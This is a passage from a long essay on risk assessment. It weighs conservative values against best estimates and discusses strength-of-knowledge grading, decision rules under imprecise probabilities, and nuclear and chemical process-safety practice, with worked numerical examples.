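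The complaint about medians and modes does not apply to Nichols and Zeckhauser's proposal, since they rejected the most likely value for the same reason, but it does apply to what an agency might do while claiming to follow them. The easiest way for the EPA to become less conservative would have been to replace its 95% confidence limit with the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed data are most probable, which Finkel classed as a mode. By Nichols and Zeckhauser's account, the confidence limit was usually two or three times higher than this estimate and occasionally several orders of magnitude higher. They also warned that small changes in the data can greatly change the maximum likelihood estimate.

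A central estimate can also measure the wrong thing. Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised the EPA for assuming that someone spends their whole life, 70 years, at the most polluted spot. Data on how often people move house suggested a central figure of about 7 years near a typical source. Finkel replied that a person who moves away from one source may well move close to another. Assessors would need to know where people go, as well as how long they stay, to find the mean lifetime exposure.

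The EPA typically had animal test results for up to four groups of rodents and used the most sensitive group, whereas Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to use all the results. Finkel answered in 1994 that if humans most resemble the sensitive group, including the other groups only moves the estimate away from the right answer. He concluded that choosing between the two methods is a policy judgement about which error is worse.

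That conclusion is only partly right. An assessor who thinks humans are equally likely to resemble each of the four groups can average the four results without judging which error is worse. But she needs those probabilities, and Finkel's premise was that scientists know very little about which group humans resemble. Much of the dispute over expected values is about whether assessors can put defensible probabilities on questions like this.

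### Who sets the degree of caution

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to keep risk assessment separate from risk management, much as EFSA's Scientific Committee lets officials decide how cautious to be. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a 1983 report by one of its committees was the first to define the basic concepts of risk assessment systematically and had a major influence on practice. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the separation stops politicians from adjusting a risk estimate to suit a policy they already favour, and stops assessors from presenting their own policy choices as scientific facts.

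In practice, risk assessment is hard to separate from risk management. A National Academies volume describes how analysts lean towards high estimates out of a sense of responsibility, because they think a false assurance of safety is far worse than a false alarm. Toxicologists and structural engineers also use safety factors, which are standard margins built into their calculations. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* concludes that these often make it difficult to tell assessment from management.

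*Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a different division of labour, in which senior officials choose how cautious to be and assessors apply that choice. Officials must delegate some decisions, and the people they delegate to may decide differently from how they would. Officials can limit this problem by fixing default assumptions in advance, including deliberately biased ones, and by demanding strong evidence before anyone departs from them. A company does much the same when it writes the rules for its risk matrix once and leaves its teams to follow them.

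The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot leave values to someone else. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* sets out Rudner's reasoning. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so to accept one, a scientist must decide that its probability is high enough. How high is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. Scientists therefore make value judgements as scientists. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

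In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey disputed the first step, holding that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses and do not accept or reject them. Likewise, the assessor in Nichols and Zeckhauser's proposal never has to decide whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, because she can report a 90% probability of the first and a 10% probability of the second.

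The philosopher Heather Douglas has defended Rudner's conclusion against this reply. As MacGillivray summarises her case, the probabilities are themselves uncertain, so the scientist still has to decide whether they are good enough to use. Scientists also have to choose models, interpret ambiguous data and select parameter values before they can calculate any probability. The EPA's choice between body weight and surface area is one example.

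MacGillivray answers that an assessor can include uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. If she thinks a probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, her probability is 10%, and she can say separately how much she expects new data to change it. She can often handle the earlier choices by carrying several options through the calculation instead of picking one. If scientists gave each method of scaling a mouse's dose a probability of 50%, the mean risk would be seven times the lower figure, and nobody would have to choose a method on ethical grounds. Officials would then apply their values openly when comparing the available policies.

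He also thinks that Rudner's argument asks too much of assessors. The harm done by overestimating a flood risk depends on whether the authorities respond by resettling a town, building a levee or improving their evacuation plans. An assessor who wanted to allow for the consequences of error would need a different estimate for each response. Other people may also use her assessment later for decisions she never foresaw. Where an agency prescribes the methods, the duty to weigh errors would fall on the agency. MacGillivray finds this version of the argument more sensible, because institutions have the time and authority to weigh errors explicitly.

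MacGillivray's answer works best when assessors have plenty of time, because even five choices with two options each produce 32 versions of an assessment. He concedes that assessors can rarely analyse every source of uncertainty formally, so they will still settle some choices by judgement, and Douglas's argument still applies to those.

Her argument is also stronger for a risk matrix than for a written assessment. Jeffrey's scientist can just report a probability, but a team filling in a matrix has to put the hazard in one cell. If the organisation tells its teams to use the mean, they no longer have to decide how cautious to be, though they still need probabilities to calculate the mean.

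Under deep uncertainty, those probabilities may not be available. MacGillivray calls calculating a single best policy in such cases "an act of faith rather than of science." He accepts that rules based on worst-case scenarios may be useful when doing too little would probably be far worse than doing too much, and gives tsunami warning systems as an example.

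## The case for best judgement with a separate rating of knowledge

Finkel would account for uncertainty in the number itself by taking it from the high end of the range, and Nichols and Zeckhauser would do so by using an average. Terje Aven, who studies risk at the University of Stavanger in Norway, would instead report much of the uncertainty beside the number. In *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, Aven (2016) concludes that assessors should avoid conservatism and instead give their best judgements, run sensitivity analyses (recalculating the result with different inputs to see how much it changes), and judge how strong the knowledge behind their probabilities is.

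Aven recognises why conservative inputs are popular. If a calculated risk meets the acceptance criterion even with them, that strongly supports the conclusion that the real risk meets it too. But he objects that assessors need best judgements to compare options meaningfully. Finkel had conceded that unequal caution makes it hard to rank different hazards, but caution can also distort a choice about a single hazard. In the Safe Work Australia warehouse example, 8 fires start per 1,000 years and the sprinklers fail to control one in ten. Suppose the owners want to switch the sprinklers off for a month of repairs. During that month, the rate of uncontrolled fires would rise from 0.8 to 8 per 1,000 years. If the assessors had cautiously assumed that the sprinklers fail half the time, they would have calculated a rise only from 4 to 8. The cautious assumption makes the repair look safer than it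 is, because it understates how much the sprinklers reduce the risk.

### What a conservative probability could mean

Aven treats a probability as the assessor's own degree of belief. He writes it P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K, which includes the assessor's data and assumptions. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, explain such probabilities with an urn. An assessor who gives an accident a probability of 1 in 100 is as confident of the accident as of drawing one particular ball at random from an urn of 100.

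Suppose the assessor believes the probability is lower than 1 in 10 but writes down 1 in 10 to be safe. A cautious estimate of a radiation dose is meant to exceed the true dose. Her probability expresses only her belief, so there is no true value for it to exceed, and she has misreported what she believes. Goerlandt and Reniers note that a subjective probability is not itself uncertain to the person who holds it.

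A "conservative probability" can still mean something in two situations. The assessor may have been cautious about a physical input to the calculation, such as the pressure at which a vessel bursts. Her result is then the probability of an accident assuming the vessel is weak, which is legitimate as long as nobody mistakes it for her probability of an accident. Or she may be estimating a long-run frequency, such as the fraction of pumps of one type that fail each year. She does not know this fraction, so she can give it a distribution and report the 95th percentile. But her probability that one such pump will fail next year should be the mean of that distribution. Goerlandt and Reniers also find these frequencies difficult to interpret. A long-run frequency is clear enough for mass-produced pumps, but less so for a plant that will be built only once.

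This reasoning supports part of Aven's conclusion. It rules out inflating a degree of belief, but it allows the assessor to use a 95th percentile of a dose or a leak rate if it is labelled as one. The case against using those values depends on how much they distort comparisons.

### Grading the knowledge

The same probability can come from decades of records or from a guess. Roger Flage and Aven proposed a scheme in 2009 for telling managers which they are looking at. Goerlandt and Reniers reproduce its criteria, which come to this:

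| | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broadly agree | Disagree |
| Phenomena and models | Well understood; models known to be accurate enough | Poorly understood; models missing or poor |

Knowledge is strong if everything in the first column applies and weak if at least one item in the second does. Otherwise it is medium.

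Researchers have drawn the grade on risk diagrams in several ways. One is to plot each risk as a bubble, with its position showing the probability and expected consequence and its size showing the grade. Aven also drew the grade as a vertical bar rising from the diagram, though this soon clutters the diagram. These diagrams have continuous axes, but a team could put the same marks in the cells of a matrix. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) applies the general idea to risk matrices.

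Goerlandt and Reniers thought the boundaries between the grades were ambiguous. They listed the 16 combinations of good and poor ratings for the four kinds of evidence, and found that only the two extremes had a clear grade. But the 2009 rule, read literally, gives the worst grade to any risk with at least one poor rating, which covers 15 of the 16 combinations. A later version counts knowledge as weak only if all four ratings are poor, so 14 of the 16 come out as medium. Under either version most risks would get the same grade, so a manager would learn little from it.

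Their solution was to give each kind of evidence its own traffic-light colour and leave the overall verdict to the decision-maker, since some people trust data and models more than expert judgement, while others trust expert judgement more. They call a judgement strong if more than 75% of the assessor's peers would support it and weak if fewer than 25% would. When rating an assumption, the assessor also considers how much of the result depends on it.

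They also suggested grading knowledge of probability and consequence separately. In shipping, for instance, engineers can simulate the damage from a collision accurately but know much less about how often collisions happen, so a single grade of "medium" would be inaccurate for both.

### Two risks in one cell

Suppose the ammonia company in the Safe Work Australia guide uses its matrix to rate the risk of a release, and comparable sites have recorded five releases in 50,000 years of combined operation. The frequency is then 1 in 10,000 a year. The knowledge is strong because the tanks are of a standard design, the experts agree, and engineers understand how ammonia spreads.

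The company also plans a new reactor. Its assessors worry about a runaway reaction, in which heat builds up faster than the cooling removes it. Such a reaction could kill as many people as a release of ammonia. One expert puts the frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year and another at 2 in 10,000. The team gives them equal weight and gets an average of about 1 in 10,000, so it puts the reactor in the same cell as the tanks. But the knowledge behind this estimate is weak, because nobody has operated the process at full scale and both experts assumed that the backup cooling would start when needed.

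A sixth release elsewhere would raise the figure for the tanks only to about 1.2 in 10,000, but a single runaway in the reactor's first year would probably make both experts abandon their estimates. A sensitivity analysis shows what else could change the reactor's rating. Using the more pessimistic expert alone only doubles the estimated frequency, which keeps it well within a category that spans a factor of ten. But suppose the frequency would be 1 in 1,000 a year without the backup cooling. The reactor would then move up a category if the cooling didn't work, so the cooling is the first thing to check.

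In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven proposes that food is safe if the probabilities of undesirable events are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough. By the same rule, a manager who finds 1 in 10,000 acceptable could accept the tanks as they are. Before letting the reactor start, she would ask for a full test of the backup cooling or install a second system. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, the PSA, has similar aims. According to its *Clarification of the risk concept*, it defines risk as the consequences of an activity with their associated uncertainty, partly so that companies do not make important decisions on "too flimsy a basis".

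Some would treat the two risks alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, holds that subjective probabilities can cover both randomness and lack of knowledge in one overall measure. If the manager had to decide today, could learn nothing more and cared only about expected deaths, the grade should make no difference. But she can usually learn more. A cooling test might change the reactor's rating, while another study of the tanks could hardly change theirs. She may also doubt the team's average, which gives two experts equal weight for no stated reason.

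### Will anyone use the grade?

A matrix sets the required response by cell, so a manager can follow every rule without looking at the knowledge grade. Something similar happened in climate assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, asked its lead authors to sort their probabilities into three categories of confidence. According to *Subjective Risk, Confidence, and Ambiguity* (2013), those distinctions did not carry over from the science part of the report to the economic evaluation.

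An organisation can prevent this by attaching a response to the grade, such as requiring a sensitivity analysis before anyone accepts a weakly supported risk. If it instead moves every such risk up one category, it brings back the conservative rating with a uniform margin. Finkel's objection to uniform margins then applies, because "weak" does not show whether the true frequency could be twice the estimate or a hundred times it. Assessors who want to avoid scrutiny would also have a reason to call their knowledge strong.

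EFSA's Scientific Committee has a different objection to verbal grades, which it considers ambiguous and likely to imply value judgements that assessors should not make. It holds that measures of evidence and expert agreement can help but are not sufficient alone, and that assessors should express as much of their combined uncertainty as they can in numbers.

There is some evidence that risk analysts like the approach. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked analysts which of several descriptions of risk they found most preferable, informative, trustworthy and justified. They favoured descriptions that included uncertainty and the strength of knowledge. But the survey measured only opinions, and a description that analysts trust may not change what managers do.

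### Paté-Cornell's levels

Aven maintains that an assessor can always assign a subjective probability, but getting anyone else to accept it may be harder. A National Academies volume observes that there is sometimes no reasonable way even to assign weights to rival assumptions, and that asking experts for their beliefs raises the question of whose to use. In an exercise from 1988 to 1990, described by Abrahamsson (2000) in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, 11 European teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility and produced widely varying estimates. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results*, report that independent analysts' estimates for industrial plants can still differ by orders of magnitude, and that it remains uncommon to state ranges of uncertainty.

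The decision determines how much analysis of uncertainty is worth attempting. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels, 0 to 5, which Abrahamsson summarises. At level 0, the analyst only identifies what could go wrong. This is enough if a fix is cheap and obviously worthwhile, or if policy tolerates no risk. At level 1, the analyst adds up worst-case assumptions to find the maximum loss, without using probabilities. A company that could survive that loss may need to know nothing more. Level 2 replaces the worst case with a plausible upper bound, for use when the worst case is uncertain or too unlikely to be meaningful. Level 3 uses a best estimate and is common in cost-benefit analysis.

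At level 4, the analyst calculates a probability distribution for the losses. She can draw it as a risk curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each size of loss. The curve can include both randomness and lack of knowledge, but a reader cannot separate them. For the reactor, she could average the two experts' estimates into one curve. At level 5, she would draw a curve for each expert, and the manager would see that they disagree by a factor of twenty. A family of curves can also show percentiles of the analyst's uncertainty about the frequency of each loss.

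An ordinary matrix can record only a level 3 rating or, if the assessors are conservative, a level 2 rating. Aven proposes adding a written description of some of what level 5 would show. Goerlandt and Reniers prefer verbal grades to families of curves because they think the curves give the false impression that analysts can quantify all uncertainty. They add that many researchers find a probability of a probability meaningless. This criticism seems weaker when each curve represents a named hypothesis, such as one expert's view of the reactor, than when it represents a percentile of an abstract frequency. Aven has since questioned, in *Three influential risk foundation papers from the 80s and 90s* (2020), how far Paté-Cornell's paper still represents the state of the art.

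### When a conservative value will do

EFSA's committee is more tolerant of conservative values than Aven is. Its panels often use them, either as defaults for many assessments or as adjustments for a particular case. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* accepts this approach as useful, but asks assessors to quantify its coverage, which is the probability that the conservative result is high enough.

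They can sometimes do this without a full distribution by using probability bounds analysis. Suppose someone's exposure to a contaminant is its concentration in a food multiplied by the amount eaten. The assessor is at least 95% sure that the concentration is below one value and at least 95% sure that the amount is below another. The exposure can exceed the product of these two values only if at least one of the values is too low, and the probability of that is at most 5% + 5% = 10%. The product therefore has a coverage of at least 90%, whatever the shape of the distributions and however the concentration and amount are related. If the concentration and amount are independent and lognormal with equal spread, the true coverage is about 99%.

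If the product is below the safety limit and officials are content with 90%, the assessor can stop. If it is above the limit, she has to refine the analysis, as she would after any screening estimate. Aven's objection still applies when someone uses the same figure to rank contaminants.

Some doubts cannot be handled even in this way. The committee wants assessors to describe them in words next to the numerical result. Assessors should also state that the result is conditional on their assumptions about those doubts, and that they do not know how likely other conditions are. For the reactor, they could report a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year if the backup cooling works, and state that nobody can say how likely it is to work.

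### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Assessors sometimes defend a range of probabilities but no single value within it. Aven and Zio (2010) include probability bounds and imprecise probabilities among the main ways of describing uncertainty. But a range alone does not determine what to do, so the manager also needs a decision rule.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the best-known one, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions that she takes seriously. She values each option a by its expected utility under whichever distribution in C is worst for that option:

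V(a) = min E_p[u(a)], over all p in C

She then picks the option with the highest V. Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951, which takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best outcomes. With a set of distributions, the averages are of expected utilities:

H(a) = α × min E_p[u(a)] + (1 − α) × max E_p[u(a)]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how pessimistic she is. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maxmin.

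Suppose the probability of an accident over a plant's remaining life is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. The accident would cost £10 million, and a safeguard costing £200,000 would prevent it. Let utility be simply the money lost, with a minus sign. With the safeguard, the loss is £200,000 whatever the probability. Without it, the expected loss lies between £10,000 and £500,000. If the team's single best judgement is 1%, the rules give these results:

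| Rule | Loss assigned to going without | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best judgement of 1% | £100,000 | Do not buy |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.25 | £132,500 | Do not buy |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | £255,000 | Buy |
| Maxmin | £500,000 | Buy |

Under the Hurwicz rule, the manager buys the safeguard if α is above about 0.39, but she cannot use evidence about the plant to decide what α should be.

Here, maxmin leads to the same choice as a conservative estimate of 5%. The two can differ when an option does better the more likely the accident is. For example, maxmin would use a probability of 0.1% to value an insurance policy that pays out more than the accident costs, while a conservative assessor would use 5% for every option. Maxmin also leaves the assessor's range intact, so a manager with a different attitude can apply another rule to the same figures.

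The main objection to maxmin is that the choice can depend entirely on the least supported distribution. Suppose nine experts put the probability at around 1% and a tenth puts it at 5%. The manager buys the safeguard because of the tenth expert alone. If he withdrew his estimate, and the highest remaining one were 1.5%, the worst expected loss would fall to £150,000 and she would not buy. If the other nine instead raised their estimates to 4%, the maxmin value of going without the safeguard would not change, although the evidence of danger would be much stronger. The Hurwicz rule has a similar defect, since it uses only the two ends of the range.

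A defender of maxmin can reply that C need not contain every proposed distribution, so the manager may leave out the tenth expert's if she does not take it seriously. But then the decision depends on which distributions she leaves out, and choosing those is much like choosing how conservative an estimate should be.

The best-judgement rule avoids this problem by using a single value, but a team that can defend only a range cannot defend 1% any better than 3%, and the manager would buy the safeguard at 3%. A sensitivity analysis makes the task easier. The safeguard is worth its price if the probability is above 2%, since 2% of £10 million is £200,000. Experts who cannot agree on a distribution may still agree on whether the probability is above 2%. If they do, a manager who is content to compare expected losses does not need maxmin or an α.

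## The case for choosing the estimate by its use

Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries seldom use only one kind of estimate. They may give the same accident a conservative dose in one document and a best-estimate dose in another, because the documents serve different purposes. They lean towards high values when judging whether a safeguard is good enough, but want central values when working out which accidents contribute most to the risk or which of two improvements to buy.

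### Three analyses of one plant

The Safety Case Forum's guide describes how this works at British nuclear sites, which use three kinds of analysis:

| Analysis | Purpose | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis analysis | Show that safeguards can cope with a defined set of faults | Conservative for consequences |
| Probabilistic safety analysis | Add up the risk from many possible accidents | Best estimates |
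| Severe accident analysis | Work out what would happen in an accident beyond that set | Best estimates |

In design basis analysis, the operator has to persuade a sceptical reader that the protection would hold. If even a high estimate of the dose is below the limit, the reader does not need to settle every detail. A probabilistic analysis must rank accidents by importance, and the Forum warns that mixing conservative figures with best estimates can misrepresent where the highest risks lie.

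Even in design basis analysis, the British regulator wants best estimates of most fault frequencies, though assessors often think otherwise. It makes an exception for natural hazards mainly because the data on the most extreme events are so uncertain. Estimates of the consequences should be conservative but not worst-case.

Assessors can sometimes estimate how often a very high consequence would occur instead of assuming it every time. Suppose a site expects to drop one waste container every 1,000 years, and 1% of its containers are highly radioactive. The assessors can analyse an ordinary drop at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year and the drop of a highly radioactive container at 1 in 100,000 a year. The Forum accepts this even when nobody knows which containers are the highly radioactive ones, and notes that the rarer fault may then not require design basis analysis. Taken too far, the same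 method could exclude any fault from design basis analysis by dividing it into sufficiently rare pieces, although the probabilistic analysis would still include them all.

### Cliff edges

Conservatism matters most where there is a cliff edge, a point at which a small change in conditions leads to much worse consequences. The Forum's example is a radioactive liquid of varying strength. The strongest liquid might generate enough heat to warm itself, which would make further kinds of accident possible. An analyst who considered only the average liquid would not list those accidents.

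The problem lies in averaging the inputs. Suppose a sea wall is 6 metres high and a flood would cost £100 million. The assessors' mean estimate for the largest tsunami the wall will face is 5 metres, with a 10% chance of more than 6. At the mean height the wall keeps the water out, so the calculated damage is zero. Nichols and Zeckhauser's method would reveal the danger because it averages the damage, which gives 10% of £100 million, or £10 million. But an assessor with time for one calculation will see the danger only if she chooses a height above 6 metres.

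Exceeding a design limit does not always cause sudden failure, known as a cliff edge. The Forum criticises analysts who assume that a building will collapse in any earthquake stronger than its design allows for. In a slightly stronger earthquake, the building is more likely to deteriorate gradually, though an operator who relies on this has to support it with evidence. The Forum advises looking especially hard for cliff edges in novel technology, because analysts are more likely to underestimate its risk.

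### The two-input rule

To calculate the dose from a release of radioactive dust, an analyst needs the amount of material, the fraction that escapes, the particle size, the weather, people's distance and breathing rate, and several other inputs. If she sets just three of these at ten times their best estimates, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, warns that analyses often drift from reasonable to extreme conservatism faster than expert analysts expect.

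Jamali had proposed a remedy a year earlier, in a technical bulletin for the US National Nuclear Security Administration. As the Safety Case Forum reports it, an analyst who cannot fully assess the uncertainties should use the mean for nearly every input and a high, "bounding" value for one or two. The result should be comparable to the 95th percentile from a full calculation. The Forum adapted this for British use, partly because some calculations have only a few inputs. It recommends using values at about the 95th percentile for a few inputs, typically two, and means for the rest. How close the result comes to the true 95th percentile depends on the number of inputs and how uncertain each one is.

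The dose estimate also depends on which two inputs the analyst chooses to raise, which the Forum does not specify. Suppose the 95th percentile is ten times the mean for two of the inputs and only 1.2 times the mean for two others. Raising the first pair from the mean to the 95th percentile multiplies the dose by 100, while raising the second pair multiplies it by 1.44. Both choices follow the rule, but only the first allows for the main uncertainties.

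Counting the conservative inputs can be difficult too. The Forum says analysts usually overestimate the fraction of material that escapes, but that generally nobody knows by how much. Some models assume that people eat more of a food than 97.5% of the population does. An analyst who raises two inputs and believes the rest are means may therefore have four or five conservative values in her calculation.

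### Best estimate plus uncertainty

The alternative is to keep every input realistic and allow for uncertainty in the result. Nuclear engineers call this "best estimate plus uncertainty". An analyst builds the most realistic model she can and gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. She then runs the model many times, drawing a new set of inputs each time, and compares a high percentile of the results with the safety limit.

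Because she can afford only so many runs, she does not know that percentile exactly. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems*, describe the use of a tolerance interval, a range calculated to contain a chosen percentile with a stated confidence. In its simplest form, the analyst runs the model 59 times and takes the highest result. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is:

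0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

She can therefore be just over 95% confident that her highest result is above the 95th percentile. If that result is also below the limit, the plant passes. She needs the same number of runs however many inputs are uncertain, so the caution does not build up as it does when she raises the inputs one by one.

This method gives a manager much of what Finkel wanted, since the final result has a known level of conservatism. But it needs a realistic model and a distribution for every important input, which are often missing for old waste or a new process. The 95% confidence accounts only for the limited number of runs, not for the chance that the model or the distributions are wrong, which Ord and colleagues thought could dominate the risk of a rare disaster.

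### Hazard studies in the process industries

In a hazard study at a chemical plant, a team conventionally records the worst credible consequence of each scenario, but people can disagree about what is credible. Teams often dismiss a scenario as "double jeopardy" if it needs two failures at the same time. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, warns that some of these combinations deserve analysis. For example, a shut-off valve that can stick without anyone noticing may already have been broken for months when a pump fails.

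Colleagues who still disagree have alternatives to entering the higher rating. CCPS's *Chemical Hazard Engineering Fundamentals (CHEF) Q&A* suggests that one member make a simplified quantitative estimate outside the meeting and report back. It also suggests splitting long chains of events into separate scenarios. For example, a team might disagree about a tank that overflows and catches fire, heating a nearby vessel until it bursts and punctures a third vessel full of toxic material. They can rate this as three scenarios, each starting with the outcome of the one before.

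In *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, the risk consultants Nicholls and Smith (2020) propose that the team rank scenarios by severity alone, to avoid the usual arguments over frequency. Scenarios that could kill several people would get a full quantitative study, those that could kill one person would get a simpler one, and minor scenarios would get neither. This screen is conservative because rating a severe scenario unlikely does not exempt it from further study. But it also requires further study of some scenarios so improbable that a quick look at their frequency would have been enough.

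### Layer of protection analysis

The simpler study is often a layer of protection analysis. CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) describes how companies developed the method in the 1990s. Until then, people had sometimes used emotional appeals to settle disputes over how many safeguards a plant needed, or had settled them "simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual". The method gave them a standard calculation and a way to reduce the number of scenarios that needed a full study.

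The analyst starts with the frequency of the event that sets off the accident and multiplies it by the probability that each independent safeguard fails:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose the level control on a solvent tank fails once in 10 years. An operator responding to an alarm fails to stop the overflow one time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The frequency of a spill is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 a year, or once in 10,000 years. Analysts generally work in powers of ten, and they don't count a safeguard that could fail for the same reason as another.

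They often take these numbers from standard tables. *Specific Is Better Than General* (Chastain, Garland and Moock, 2022) reports that a committee set many of the industry's standard values by consensus because companies had published so little data. Chastain and his co-authors, who work at Eastman Chemical, say many users find the values too pessimistic compared with their own experience. Even the guidelines that contain the tables recommend real plant data as more accurate.

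A flammable spill kills someone only if it ignites and someone is nearby. Analysts call the probabilities of these steps conditional modifiers. According to CCPS, the easiest approach is to assume that every flammable release ignites and to set the company's risk target to account for that assumption. This can greatly overstate the risk, and it hides the difference between releases that are likely to ignite and those that are not. An analyst who includes a modifier may use a best estimate. In one of CCPS's examples, nitrogen leaks into a small building, and the modifier is a best estimate of the fraction of leaks large enough to make the air unsafe to breathe.

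The same study can combine conservative safeguard probabilities with best-estimate modifiers. This is reasonable as long as the company chose its target for that mixture. If one site assumes that every release ignites and another uses a realistic probability, the two sites need different targets to reach the same level of safety.

### Uncertain failure rates

IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems, requires analysts to allow for uncertainty in their data. *Incertitudes dans les calculs de fiabilité selon les normes IEC 61508* (Boiteau, Doux and colleagues, 2016) describes the two methods the standard offers. In the first, the analyst replaces the average failure rate of each component with its 70% upper confidence bound. In the second, she gives each rate a distribution, simulates the whole system many times, and takes a conservative value from the results, such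 as one that has a 90% chance of being worse than the true value. The second method is much like best estimate plus uncertainty, because it applies the caution to the result rather than to the inputs.

Boiteau and colleagues tried both on a pair of level sensors that must both work to detect overfilling. The failure database contained a single failure in 561,000 hours of operation. They obtained these probabilities that the pair would fail when needed:

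| Method | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate | About 0.6% |
| 70% bound for each sensor | About 1.3% |
| 90% value from the simulation | About 1.1% |

The standard sorts safety systems into integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of failure probability. Level 2 covers 0.1% to 1%, and level 1 covers 1% to 10%. Allowing for uncertainty by either method therefore moved the sensors down a level. When either sensor alone was enough to detect overfilling, all three calculations gave level 3.

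The 70% bound was more cautious than the 90% value partly because the two methods assumed different distributions. The distribution behind the 70% bound has a mean failure rate of two failures in 561,000 hours, although the database recorded only one. Boiteau and colleagues warn that the first method could lead companies to buy more protection than the standard requires. They also report that companies rarely meet the requirement to allow for uncertainty at all.

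### Screen, refine, compare

These practices suggest a sequence. An assessor first screens risks with conservative values and sets aside those that pass. She then refines the estimates for the rest and uses best estimates to choose between ways of reducing the risks that remain.

Bunn (2018), in *Guidance on ALARP for Major Hazard Facilities*, considers a risk matrix useful for initial screening but of limited value for major hazards, which nearly always fall into the top two severity categories. He recommends matching the depth of analysis to the size of the hazard and using full quantitative methods for novel systems and for decisions in which reducing one risk increases another. The consultancy Primatech adds, in *Uncertainty and Subjectivity in Using Risk Matrices*, that a matrix represents uncertainty only through the width of its categories, and that companies that ignore uncertainty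 may accept intolerable risks.

The solvent tank shows how the second stage works. Nicholls and Smith reproduce a proposed target of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident at a new plant that could kill one person. If every spill ignites and someone is always nearby, the frequency of a fatal fire is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the target. Suppose better data show that only one spill in 10 ignites. The frequency then falls to 1 in 100,000 a year, which meets the target. The analyst does not need to find out how often people are near the tank, and keeping the assumption that someone is always there leaves a safety margin.

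The Safety Case Forum gives similar advice about doses. If a calculated dose is between 20 and 40 mSv, just above the usual threshold for design basis analysis, it is worth searching hard for cautious assumptions that the analyst can relax while still allowing for the uncertainty. If the dose is 19 mSv and the analyst can show that her assumptions were cautious, she should leave it at 19 rather than raise it above the threshold to be safe.

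This advice has a risk that the Forum does not discuss. If analysts re-examine only the results above the threshold, they will correct many overestimates but miss any underestimates that put a result below it. The remaining errors will then tend to understate the risk. The sequence is safe only if the first screen was conservative enough to miss very few real dangers, so someone should also check a sample of the risks it set aside.

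The third stage needs best estimates because a conservative assumption can hide the benefit of an improvement, as Aven objected. Suppose the tank's owners can either install another shut-off, which would make spills ten times rarer, or remove ignition sources, which would cut the chance of ignition from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Either option would reduce fatal fires by a factor of ten. But if the analyst still assumes that every spill ignites, removing ignition sources appears to have no benefit.

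### Numbers reused for another purpose

The main practical objection is that people rarely use a number only for its original purpose. CCPS reports that some companies now use layer of protection analysis for many tasks beyond its original one. Suggested uses include operator training, emergency planning and deciding where to put buildings. Nicholls and Smith complain that companies have extended hazard studies into risk assessments to save time.

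At nuclear sites, analysts often save effort by copying the conservative doses from design basis analysis into the probabilistic analysis. The Safety Case Forum gives a common formula for a worker's annual risk of death from an accident:

risk = dose in sieverts × 0.05 × accident frequency

An accident with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year might have a conservative dose of 60 mSv and a best-estimate dose of 15 mSv. The conservative dose gives a risk of 3 in a million a year. The formula also leaves out the chance that the worker is absent, although a site typically needs five shift workers to keep one on duty at all times. With the best-estimate dose and a one in five chance that the worker is present, the risk is 0.15 in a million a year, or 20 times lower. An analyst who used the first figure to rank this accident against others would place it far too high, unless the other risks were equally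 exaggerated.

Reuse can also make a risk look too small. British regulators treat a worker's total risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year, and Nicholls and Smith find that analysts often compare the risk from a single accident scenario with such limits. Someone exposed to ten scenarios, each just under the limit, would face a total risk of almost ten times the limit. The target used for the solvent tank avoids this error because its designers assumed that ten scenarios contribute to the risk.

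People may also count the same safety margin more than once. For the accident above, the margin is a factor of four. If engineers discovered a fault that doubled the dose, they could correctly reply that the margin covers it, and they could say the same about a second fault that doubled it again. A third would take the dose to 120 mSv, more than the margin covers, but someone who considered that fault alone might still cite the original margin. The Safety Case Forum has seen operators cite one conservatism in answer to a series of problems until none of it was left.

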